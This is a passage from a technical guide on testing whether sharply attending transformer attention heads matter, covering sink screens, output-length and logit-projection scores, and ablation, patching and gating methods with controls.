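If a head gives the sink token an attention weight of 0.9 and its output is zero, the sink's value vector can be at most 11% as long as the longest value vector. If the sink's value vector is much longer than that, the head is not a no-op.

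Fesser and colleagues classify sinks by comparing the length of the sink's value vector with that of other tokens, and by measuring the stable rank of the head's output across positions. The stable rank is close to 1 when every position receives a multiple of the same vector. In the largest version of DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, one group of sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Another group, in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length, and the heads' outputs had a stable rank of about 1.

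Fesser and colleagues then intervened on both groups and measured the change in the model's final representations of image patches. Zeroing a no-op sink's value vector had little effect, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector, or blocking attention to the sink, changed the representations much more. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value vector also changed them substantially. Replacing it with the value vector of a sink from another image changed them much less, so in the heads they tested, the broadcast vector was largely the same for every image.

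These results need some adjustment for left-to-right language models. The first position in such a model can't receive information from later ones, so if every text begins with the same start token, that token's value vector in a given head is always the same. The head can vary how much of this vector it adds, but the vector itself contains no information about the text. A later full stop or line break can contain information from earlier tokens, so a head that uses one as a sink could pass that information to other positions. Delimiters therefore deserve a closer check than the start token before masking.

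Researchers should flag a head with a high sink score but keep it on the list. They can first check whether the score is still high at the positions where the behaviour occurs and, if it is, compare the length of the sink's value vector with those of other tokens. To save time, they can then ablate all the flagged heads together on the task of interest. If performance holds up, they can set those heads aside for that task only, and if it falls, they can test smaller groups to narrow down which heads are responsible. They should ablate with zeros as well as with average outputs, because replacing a head's output with its average changes little when the head adds nearly the same output at every position.

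## Checking what a sharply attending head writes

A sharp head can pass the sink screen and still have no effect on the behaviour. It may write very little from the token it attends to, or write a large vector that does not affect the answer. The information it reads from that position may also have little to do with the token there, which would make its attention pattern a misleading guide to what it does. Researchers can check for all three problems before they ablate any heads.

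### How much the head writes

The token at position $j$ adds the vector $A_{ij} W_O v_j$ to a head's output at position $i$. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed judging a token's contribution by the length of this vector instead of by the weight $A_{ij}$. A year later, Elhage and colleagues plotted value-weighted patterns, which use the length of $v_j$ before the output projection. Including $W_O$ is more accurate, because the projection can stretch some value vectors and shrink others.

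Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.95 to a token whose transformed vector, $W_O v_j$, has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.05 to a token whose transformed vector has length 4. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.095 and the second a vector of length 0.2, so the token with the smaller weight contributes more. The row's entropy is only 0.20 nats, so the head would rank as very sharp, but its output can't be longer than 0.295.

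Suppose another head attends equally to five tokens whose transformed vectors all have length 2 and point the same way. Each token contributes a vector of length 0.4, so the head writes a vector of length 2, at least 6.8 times as long as the sharp head's output. If the five vectors were perpendicular, the output would have length 0.89, and if they cancelled out, it would be zero. Researchers should therefore measure each token's contribution separately when comparing tokens within a head, but use the length of the summed contributions when comparing heads.

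Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the standard deviation of the transformed vectors' lengths averaged 22% of the mean, so the correction is modest for most tokens. It matters most for the separator token that BERT places after each passage, where the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69. Heads attended heavily to separators, but the separators contributed little to the heads' output, much like sink tokens in language models. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, so a high weight didn't usually go with a short vector.

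After the sink screen, weighting attention by the length of the transformed vectors will change the account of some heads much more than others. In the most variable head, these lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Averaged over heads, rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75) but received almost the same attention as common ones (0.06). A head that attends sharply to "the" therefore probably writes less than one that attends just as sharply to an unusual name.

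The best way to judge the length of a head's output is to compare it with the output lengths of other heads in its layer. This measure did best among the 12 scores that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested. An unusually short output is a reason to doubt that a head matters, but a head with a long output could still be irrelevant to the behaviour.

### Whether the output points towards the answer

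In a well-studied task, a model should continue "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, "name mover" heads attend from the last position to "Anna" and write a vector that raises its logit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes "negative name mover" heads as having similar properties but writing in the opposite direction to the names they attend to. Attention patterns alone would therefore not show which heads raise the logit of "Anna" and which lower it.

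To find out, researchers can project the head's output onto the answer's unembedding direction. A model computes its logits by multiplying its final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row, $u_y$, for each token $y$. The dot product of $u_y$ with a head's output estimates how much the head directly adds to the logit of $y$. The share that comes from position $j$ is

$$\phi_{ij} = A_{ij}\, u_y^\top W_O v_j.$$

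A positive value raises the answer's logit and a negative one lowers it. If the output is perpendicular to $u_y$, the value is zero regardless of the output's length.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses this projection to build LOCOS, a score for finding heads that retrieve information from a long text when the model can't just copy the answer. An earlier method credits a head when the token it attends to most is inside the relevant passage and is also the token the model produces. This works for copying but fails when the model has to infer the answer.

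In one illustration, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is the name "Yuki". The first gives those words an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". The second gives them a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that logit, so ranking the heads by attention weight would pick the wrong one.

LOCOS adds up $\phi_{ij}$ over the relevant passage $P$ and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text:

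$$S = \sum_{j \in P} \phi_{ij} - \frac{|P|}{N - |P|} \sum_{j \notin P} \phi_{ij},$$

where $|P|$ is the number of tokens in the passage and $N$ the number in the whole text. The final score averages $S$ over the answer tokens of many prompts. In a made-up example from the paper, a 12-token passage in a text of 3,000 tokens contributes 4.7, and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. Scaled to 12 tokens, that total is 0.23, so the score is about 4.5. LOCOS therefore measures how much more the passage contributes per token than the rest of the text does. A head with a high score can still get most of its total contribution from elsewhere, as this one does.

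To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues replaced the queries of the top-scoring heads with an average query. This leaves the OV side unchanged, but where each head attends no longer depends on the content at the reading position. They scored the model's answers to 800 questions from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answers. The unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

| How the ablated heads were chosen | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
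|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Attention and token matching, on copying questions | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Attention and token matching, on inference questions | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, so the heads that LOCOS selects matter as a group. But unlike the older method, LOCOS both uses the head's output and contrasts the passage with the rest of the text. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gema and colleagues computed the same contrast from attention weights alone. Ablating the top 50 heads on that ranking lowered the score to 0.148, which closes about half of the gap between LOCOS and the best token-matching baseline without any information about what the heads write.

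How much the projection helps also varies between models. On Qwen3-32B, ablating 50 heads chosen by LOCOS left a score of 0.077, compared with 0.346 for the attention-only version. The two performed about equally on two other models. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version did better, and ablating the top 20 heads it chose left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Knowing where a head attends relative to a known passage can be very informative, but attention entropy doesn't include that information.

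The test may be circular, because LOCOS selects heads whose output points towards the answer, so removing them should make the answer less likely whether or not they retrieve anything. To address this, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as adding to the answer's logit mainly from outside the passage, and performance barely changed. This control is weaker than it seems, because a head can also get a negative score by writing against the answer from inside the passage, and ablating such a head wouldn't be expected to hurt performance.

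Results on other tasks are better evidence that the heads retrieve information. Ablating the top LOCOS heads left factual recall and simple arithmetic close to normal. On Qwen3-8B, the same ablation cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on questions about where an object ends up in a story. The effect on these questions was less consistent in other models. Across six models and the same two tests, ablating the LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six of the 12 cases.

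### Combining size and direction

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) combine size and direction in an influence score for a classifier that detects prompt injection, which is text written to hijack a language model. A head scores highly only if three quantities are all large, because the score multiplies them. They are the head's projection onto the direction that separates "injection" from "benign", the head's share of its layer's attention output, and the layer's share of the total across layers.

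Ablating six heads chosen by the influence score for their role in correctly detected attacks lowered F1 by 0.014, while ablating six chosen by projection alone lowered it by 0.009. F1 balances missed attacks against false alarms. For correctly classified benign prompts, the order was reversed, and F1 fell by 0.009 with the influence score and 0.015 with projection alone. Neither ranking is consistently better, and all the effects are small. The comparison also lacks random heads and heads chosen by attention, so we can't tell how much either score improves on simpler choices.

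The heads chosen for benign prompts weren't specific to them either. After Bouger and colleagues ablated the six with the highest influence scores, the classifier missed 138 more of roughly 10,000 attacks but misclassified only nine more of roughly 20,000 benign prompts.

The formula for a head's share has another weakness. If $z$ is the head's output and $r$ is its layer's combined output, the share is proportional to

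$$\max\big(\|r\|_1 - \|z - r\|_1,\ 0\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Take $r = (3, 1)$ and $z = (-1, 0)$. The two terms are 4 and 5, so the head's share is zero, and so is its influence score. A head that opposes the rest of its layer can therefore drop out of the ranking even if its projection is large, which could hide heads that act like the negative name movers.

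### Heads that act through later layers

Projecting a head's output directly onto the answer leaves out what later layers do with it. In the GPT-2 small example, another group, the "S-inhibition" heads, attend to the second "Tom". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which described this circuit, found that patching their effect on the name movers' queries made the name movers attend more to the first "Tom" and less to "Anna". S-inhibition heads affect the answer by changing where other heads attend, so their own output need not point towards either name, and a direct projection could give them a score near zero.

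MLP layers cause a similar problem, because a head's output may point towards the answer only after an MLP has transformed it. A tuned lens, which learns a linear map from each layer to the final one, can correct for some of this later processing. On Gemma-3-27B, it revealed two heads in layer 11 that LOCOS had missed. However, Gema and colleagues note that no linear map can capture what the MLPs do.

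Gema and colleagues also scored each head by activation patching, which does include later layers. Only two of the top ten heads by patching on Qwen3-8B, and three on Gemma-3-12B, were also in LOCOS's top ten. Two random lists of ten from Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads would share 0.09 heads on average, so an overlap of two is far above chance, but the other eight heads on each list still differ. They therefore treat the top LOCOS heads as important collectively and don't claim that each one is important.

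A score that doesn't refer to the answer can avoid this problem. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, measures how many different directions a head writes in as the input changes. Each row of a matrix holds the head's output at the relevant position on one input. If the matrix has singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which measure how strongly the outputs extend along each direction, the participation ratio is

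$$PR = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

This is the formula for the effective number of attended tokens, applied to directions in the output. The ratio is 1 for a head that writes the same vector on every input, even if the vector is long, and 22 for a head that writes equally strongly in 22 perpendicular directions.

Xu tested the idea on a model with 51 million parameters that learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Four of its 128 heads stood out, with ratios that rose from about 2 to about 22 as the model learned the task. Ablating all four in the trained model lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15, while accuracy was 0.85 after ablating four other heads from the same layer. No single head accounted for the whole effect, since ablating only the most important one lowered accuracy to 0.60, and ablating any one of the other three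 left it at 0.77 or above.

For larger models, Xu ranks heads by their participation ratio summed over training. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, ablating six of the top heads lowered accuracy on an induction task from 16.1% to 0.85%, while ablating matched control heads lowered it to 10.6%. Three of the six were induction heads, and ablating any one of them lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The other three attended to the previous token, and ablating any one of them lowered accuracy by at most one point.

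Xu calls those three heads false positives, but they may contribute indirectly. In three models with about a billion active parameters, ablating the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads together reduced induction accuracy from 1.0–4.8% to 0–0.3%. This is consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads.

The participation ratio doesn't measure a head's relevance to a given task. In a model with 410 million parameters, only three of the 11 heads with a strong induction pattern ranked in the top 30. In larger models where most heads attend to a sink, most of the top-ranked heads were general-purpose heads in early layers. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of a head's outputs, since doubling or halving them all leaves it unchanged. Xu computes it before the output projection, so a head whose $W_O$ was zero could still score highly. The ratio works best alongside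 the length of the output vectors, which can rule out heads that write varied but negligible vectors.

### What the attended position contains

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so when a head in a middle layer attends to a word, it may be using information from elsewhere in the text. Researchers can assume only in the first layer that the word's position contains little besides the token and its place in the sequence.

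Luger and colleagues found a head in a middle layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 that, in a text about a trip to Zambia, attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The attention is sharp, with a weight of 0.87, but the words don't explain the connection.

In other examples, the head seems to attend to things that don't belong with the current token. It attends to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team for which Jason Kidd is better known. In a sentence written as a test, it attends from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of Modrić, who did. The Knicks example alone suggests almost the opposite, that the head links basketball teams to their players.

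To test this, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that list five cities as being in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's queries and keys help explain why. After subtracting the average country query and average city key, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's QK side reverses the relationship.

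This still doesn't explain the "a", which isn't a place. Luger and colleagues broke the attention score down into interactions between features, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to concepts. The largest interaction was between an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". They traced the Zambian feature to an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity mentioned earlier in the text. That head writes Zambian features at "a", which the later head uses in its keys.

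Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, cut it to 0.10. When each of the other 51 African countries was used as the replacement, the median was 0.27. This is well above the figure for Zambia, as the explanation predicts. But it is also far below 0.87, so something particular to Ivory Coast in this text must account for much of the original attention. Removing the earlier head's output at "a" and measuring the later head's attention again would test the explanation more directly.

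Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand this head. Some of the texts on which it attends most strongly don't involve places, and others link places in the same region. Their tests also measure only where the head attends, not how much the model's output depends on it.

A more ordinary pattern can also mislead. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for name movers in Pythia 1B, using sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. The strongest candidate attended to the correct name about 20 times as much as to the other name. Yet ablating the top five candidates raised accuracy by 7 percentage points from 90.4%. Ablating random heads from the same layers raised it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0. The improvement may therefore be chance, but there was no sign that ablating the candidates reduced accuracy.

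Xu suggests that earlier heads have already encoded the answer by the time these heads attend to the name. Ablating the previous-token heads, most of which are in earlier layers, lowered accuracy by 82 points, which supports this. But the name-mover candidates seem to contribute when other heads are missing. Ablating five heads that attend to the repeated name lowered accuracy by 33 points, and ablating the candidates as well increased the drop to 53 points. With both groups ablated, the model favoured the wrong name on average.

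## Testing the chosen heads by ablation and patching

After checking a head's attention and output, a researcher still has to intervene on the head to learn whether a behaviour depends on it. The researcher must decide where in the computation to intervene, what to replace the head's normal activity with, how to measure the behaviour, and which other heads to use for comparison. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows how much these decisions matter in GPT-2 small. Each example contains four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should produce the fourth. Huang used 200 examples, half to choose heads and half to test them.

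### Where to intervene

Most software applies the output projection to the stacked results of all the heads in a layer at once. The projection can mix contributions from every head into each entry of its output, so to ablate one head, a researcher must zero that head's slice of the projection's input.

An easy mistake is to zero a slice of the projection's output instead of its input. In GPT-2 small, the input has 64 entries for each of a layer's 12 heads, and the output has the same total of 768, so the faulty code runs without an error. Huang found this mistake in existing code and compared its results with those of correct ablation. Across the model's 144 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again did not overlap. A ranking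 from the faulty method is therefore almost worthless as evidence about individual heads.

Some newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Zeroing a shared value matrix would disable the whole group, but each head still has its own slice of the output projection's input. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) computes each slice's width from the input's actual width and the number of heads, which works with or without grouped-query attention.

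Simple checks can catch most mistakes. Huang's code checks that the intervention zeroes only the requested slice and that removing the intervention restores the original output. Zeroing the matching block of the output matrix should also give the same result as zeroing the slice. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this equivalence for edits to a single component, so a difference larger than rounding error means one of the two implementations is wrong.

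### What to put in place of the output

A head's output on an input $x$ is the sum of its average output and a deviation, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a head writes the same vector on every input, mean ablation has no effect, but zero ablation may greatly reduce the model's performance. Mean ablation is therefore better for testing whether a head passes on information that varies between prompts, and zero ablation is better for testing whether the model needs the head's output at all.

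Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a head's output can harm a model's performance. The replacement deletes information about the input, and the researcher wants to measure the effect of that loss. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, substituting the head's output on another prompt (resample ablation) may remove the name "Anna" and insert "Maria". Replacing the output with zeros can have a similar effect if later layers never received such a value in training.

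Li and Janson propose replacing the output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x \mid a),\ \mathcal{M}(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}(x \mid a)$ is the model's prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures its distance from the normal prediction. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the average output. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, so they attribute any extra damage from such methods to spoofing.

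They compared the methods on GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP layers, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The last column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method, for the median component.

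| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Output on another prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

By this estimate, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing. The correlations are weaker evidence, because counterfactual ablation is itself an imperfect measure. Optimal ablation is also imperfect, because if most of the prompts have the same answer, the fitted constant may supply it and make the head look unimportant. It is safer to use prompts with varied answers, and to fit the constant on one sample and measure the damage on another.

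The choice of replacement doesn't always matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Replacing them with zeros reduced performance by 40.6%, and replacing them with averages reduced it by 36.3%. This difference is within the variation between samples of the data.

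In other cases, the choice between zero and mean ablation can reverse the conclusion. A small informal experiment from 2026 examined a feature in layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B that responds to repeated words. Zeroing one head cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that a single head drove the feature. But replacing that head's output with its average (mean ablation) raised the activation by 7%, and mean ablation of any head in the layer changed it by no more than about 14%.

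Mean ablation may still have given the wrong answer, because the experiment averaged over the same prompts it used for testing, and all of them contained a repeated word. If the head signals a repeated word by writing the same vector each time, the average preserves that signal. Also averaging over prompts without repetition would test this explanation. The experiment covered only one layer of one model, so it can't show how often the two methods disagree.

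Researchers can run both methods with little extra work and report any disagreement. But mean ablation isn't always informative. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, the practical versions of it often barely distinguished between groups of heads, so the study used zero ablation. It interprets a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads when they are removed completely.

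### Patching between paired prompts

Patching needs a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching, noising and denoising. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is enough to restore the behaviour.

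Noising and denoising can identify different components. If a behaviour requires two heads together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either head is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it.

Patching also misses components that do the same thing on both prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't find the components that detect that the answer should be a country, but ablation could.

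Khemais expresses the difference between patching and ablation in a simplified model where each head adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a fixed vector to the residual stream. Let $\beta$ be the effect of one unit of that vector on the score for the answer. Patching the head from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ and ablating it on prompt $B$ change the score by

$$\text{patching: } \beta(\alpha_A - \alpha_B), \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta\,\alpha_B.$$

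If $\beta = 1$ and the head writes 5 units on both prompts, patching changes nothing and ablation lowers the score by 5. If it instead writes 3 units on $A$ and none on $B$, patching raises the score by 3 and ablation changes nothing. The size of one effect therefore doesn't limit the size of the other. The arithmetic is less simple in real models because ablating a head also changes the input to the MLP in its own layer.

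The effects of ablation and patching can peak in different layers. For the heads numbered 2 in TabPFN, on one task, the ablation effect peaked in layer 0 and the patching effect in layer 6. An early head may process every input in the same way, so ablating it hurts performance but patching it has no effect. Patching has its largest effects where heads carry the information that differs between the prompts.

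Denoising also tends to favour later components, because a clean activation from a late layer already reflects everything before it. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". In a corrupted run, restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", but restoring only the head doesn't, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Noising shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary.

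Taken to the extreme, this makes patching uninformative. Gupta and colleagues replaced TabPFN's whole residual stream with its clean version and recovered about 100% of the prediction at every layer. One would expect full recovery however the model works, because later layers then receive nothing from the corrupted run. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless interpret the recovery as a sign that the model's representation is highly distributed.

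Patching and ablation can also give very different results in trained language models. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) used patching to find components that restored a behaviour, then zeroed the same components together on the clean prompt. Across five examples, the two effects differed by 0.224 to 0.852, on a scale where 1 means that patching fully restores the behaviour.

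### Replacing only the attention pattern

Ablating a head's output tests the whole head. If a researcher chose the head for its sharp attention, it is also worth testing whether the attention pattern itself matters. To do this, replace the pattern $A$ with another pattern $P$ whose rows also sum to one, and keep the value vectors:

$$\tilde{r}_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j.$$

*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) uses this formula to give some heads fixed attention patterns partway through training. These patterns no longer depend on the input, but the heads' outputs still do, through the value vectors.

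The replacement pattern $P$ determines what the test measures. A uniform pattern removes all selectivity. The head's average pattern keeps any preference for particular positions and removes only the variation that depends on the text. If a head always attends one token back, its average pattern is the same as its normal one, so the replacement has no effect even if the head is important.

Ablation and patching can agree in practice. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) applied both to 180 small transformers with two or three layers and reported the same result for each method. Replacing attention patterns one head at a time gave the same trend as replacing them all at once, though the effects were generally weaker.

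Shuffling the weights in each row is the most direct control for entropy, because it moves the attention to other tokens but leaves the entropy unchanged. If a uniform pattern hurts the model and a shuffled one doesn't, the head's attention has to be concentrated, but not on those particular tokens. If both hurt, the choice of token probably matters.

*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) includes a similar control in a study of models that can take hidden intermediate steps before answering questions about images. The researchers removed those steps and changed only how the answer tokens distributed their attention over the image. One version used the attention pattern from the removed steps, and the other used equally sharp attention to random locations. On questions where the hidden steps had helped, the two versions differed by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Sharp attention to random locations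 therefore produced most of the recovery that copying the original pattern did. The intervention covered whole layers, so the result may not apply to single heads.

If ablating a head's output hurts performance but making its attention uniform doesn't, the head matters for some reason other than its sharpness. In that case, selecting the head by entropy worked either by luck or because sharpness correlates with something else that matters.

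### Choosing a metric

Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it can hide changes when it is close to 0% or 100%. GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on Huang's copying task and 0.0% on a set of simple additions. Its accuracy on the additions could not fall further, and on the copying task it could become much less confident without changing its answers.

Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 nats on the copying task and −7.44 nats on the additions. The copying average corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.44. A drop of 0.4 nats would lower that to about 0.29, and the right answer could still be the model's top prediction.

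Log-probability can also mislead, because an intervention that spreads probability across many tokens lowers the log-probability of the right answer even if its margin over a natural wrong answer, such as the other name in the sentence, stays the same. When such a wrong answer exists, measuring the difference between the two log-probabilities removes most of this effect. Accuracy is still worth reporting, because it shows whether the intervention changes the model's answer.

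### Held-out data and matched heads

Some heads will always be at the top of a ranking, even if none of them matters. Suppose all 144 heads have no effect, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The five largest measured effects would still average about 0.22 nats. Measuring the selected heads again on new data removes this bias.

Huang used half the examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects, then measured those heads' effects on the other half. The table compares the five heads with 1,000 random draws of five heads from the whole model and 1,000 draws of five unselected heads from the same layers. Each figure is the average effect of ablating the heads one at a time.

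| Heads | Fall in log-probability (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Same layers, not selected | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

No control draw matched the top five. The ranking was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves. Huang did not ablate the five heads together, so the results don't show how much damage that would do.

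The comparison with matched heads is less demanding than it looks. Huang selected the heads by their measured effects, so the unselected heads in the same layers had smaller effects by construction. The ranking was so stable that the top five were almost certain to have larger effects than the matched heads again on new data. The comparison is a much harder test for heads chosen by entropy, because entropy doesn't use the measured effects.

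*Start Making Sense(s)* provides a precedent for this harder test. In its smaller model, the researchers used as controls the heads in the same layer whose attention to the revealing word had not risen with performance, so they picked both groups without using ablation results.

### Generic disruption or part of the task

A head can pass these tests because it is useful for almost everything. Three of Huang's five heads are in the first layer (heads 0, 7 and 10), one is in the second (head 3) and one is in the last (head 0). The task resembles the one induction heads perform, but an induction head depends on information that a head in an earlier layer has copied. The three first-layer heads therefore can't be induction heads in that sense, although they may supply information that later heads need. Prefix-matching scores would show whether either of the other two is an induction head.

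The copying task also doesn't require induction. The right word is always four tokens before the last position, so a head could find it from its position alone. Varying the sequence length would distinguish induction from this use of position.

To test whether the heads were specific to copying, Huang subtracted the effect of ablating them on addition from the effect on copying. Ablation lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 nats, two thirds as much as for copying, which left a difference of 0.139 nats. Random heads gave a difference at least as large in about 8% of draws (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed in advance to report, the difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is therefore weak.

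The result was clearer in DistilGPT2, where ablating the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.586 nats on average. The drop differed by 0.492 nats between the two tasks (p = 0.001). The same procedure can therefore find task-specific heads in one model and mostly general ones in another.

Addition is also a poor control task for these models, since both got every sum wrong. A change in the probability of the correct answer is hard to compare between a task the model fails and one it can do. A better control would have the same format as the main task and be about as easy for the model.

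Using several control tasks makes the test stricter. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, scores each head by the damage its ablation does to one type of problem, minus the most damage it does to any other type. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating five heads chosen for problems about adding and subtracting clock times lowered the log-probability of the right answer on those problems by 1.875 nats. The largest drop on any other type of problem was 0.486 nats.

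The leading head in that set is in the first layer. After ablating it, Quirke restored its normal output only at the prompt positions, which repaired 82% of the damage. Restoring it only at the answer positions repaired 6%. So far, the results fit the idea that the head signals which operation the model should perform.

If so, copying the head's output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem should push the model towards adding. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, but it rose more, by 1.338 nats, in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. Other numbers and answers in other formats also became more likely, so the head's output seems to carry general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

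Quirke also used same-answer controls, in which the source prompt has the same answer as in the main test but reaches it by a different computation. These controls can show whether an intervention only makes a particular answer more likely. In one experiment, Quirke adjusted a direction in Qwen's activations that carries information about choosing items by order, such as the largest or smallest. This raised the log-probability of the expected answer by 0.222 nats, but the same-answer controls changed it by about as much. Where the competing answers were closest in probability, the model's top answer didn't change.

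In Quirke's evidence matrix, eight heads or sets of heads repaired the damage from the prompt side, but none transferred a computation cleanly to another prompt. This doesn't prove that no head can. The method worked when Quirke added a known task vector to a prompt that left the task open, raising the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. But the main tests required overriding an explicit instruction, and the same vector failed to do that. The heads still matter for their tasks, but the experiments don't support the claim that any of them carries the operation itself.

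### Fitting gates to all heads at once

Ablating heads one at a time measures each head's effect while all the others are working. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts all the heads together. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 just before the output projection. It fits these gates to improve the model's predictions on a task while keeping the model's weights fixed.

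A head that doesn't affect the task could end up with any gate value, so the gates are fitted twice from the same starting point. One fit pushes the gates slightly towards 1, giving $G^+$, and the other pushes them slightly towards 0, giving $G^-$. Comparing $G^+$ with $G^-$ sorts the heads into three groups.

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: helps with the task | High | High | $G^-$ |
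| Interfering: makes the task harder | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant: makes little difference | High | Low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ |

Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On average, 52.6% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation on maths problems, compared with 25.6% on syntax and 27.4% on common-sense questions. Turning heads off in order of their scores changed performance in the expected direction. Heads previously identified by patching also tended to score highly.

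A head's role often changed between fits with different random seeds. Across all tasks, 84% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten fits. The share that were facilitating in all ten was at most 1.5% on syntax, and on maths it ranged from 18.3% to 38.3% depending on the model. A single fit is therefore not enough to dismiss a head as irrelevant. The method may also share some of the biases of zero ablation, since the gates shrink a head's output towards zero.

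A variant of the method tests for specificity by fitting gates to preserve one version of a task and disrupt another. For example, a model can learn to turn singular nouns into plurals from an instruction or from examples in the prompt. Gates fitted on five other tasks to disrupt instructions lowered accuracy on plurals from 98% to 0% with an instruction, but only to 92% with examples. Gates fitted to disrupt learning from examples were less selective, lowering accuracy to 0% with examples but also to 21% with an instruction. How well the two sets of heads can be separated therefore depends on the task and on which version the researcher tries to preserve.

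### A proposed test for heads chosen by entropy

The following procedure adapts these methods to attention entropy. It is a proposal, not an established protocol.

1. Split the prompts in half, keeping prompts with the same names or wording together. On the first half, compute entropy, screen for sink tokens and choose the shortlist. Fix the number of heads, the metric and the interventions before looking at any results from the second half.
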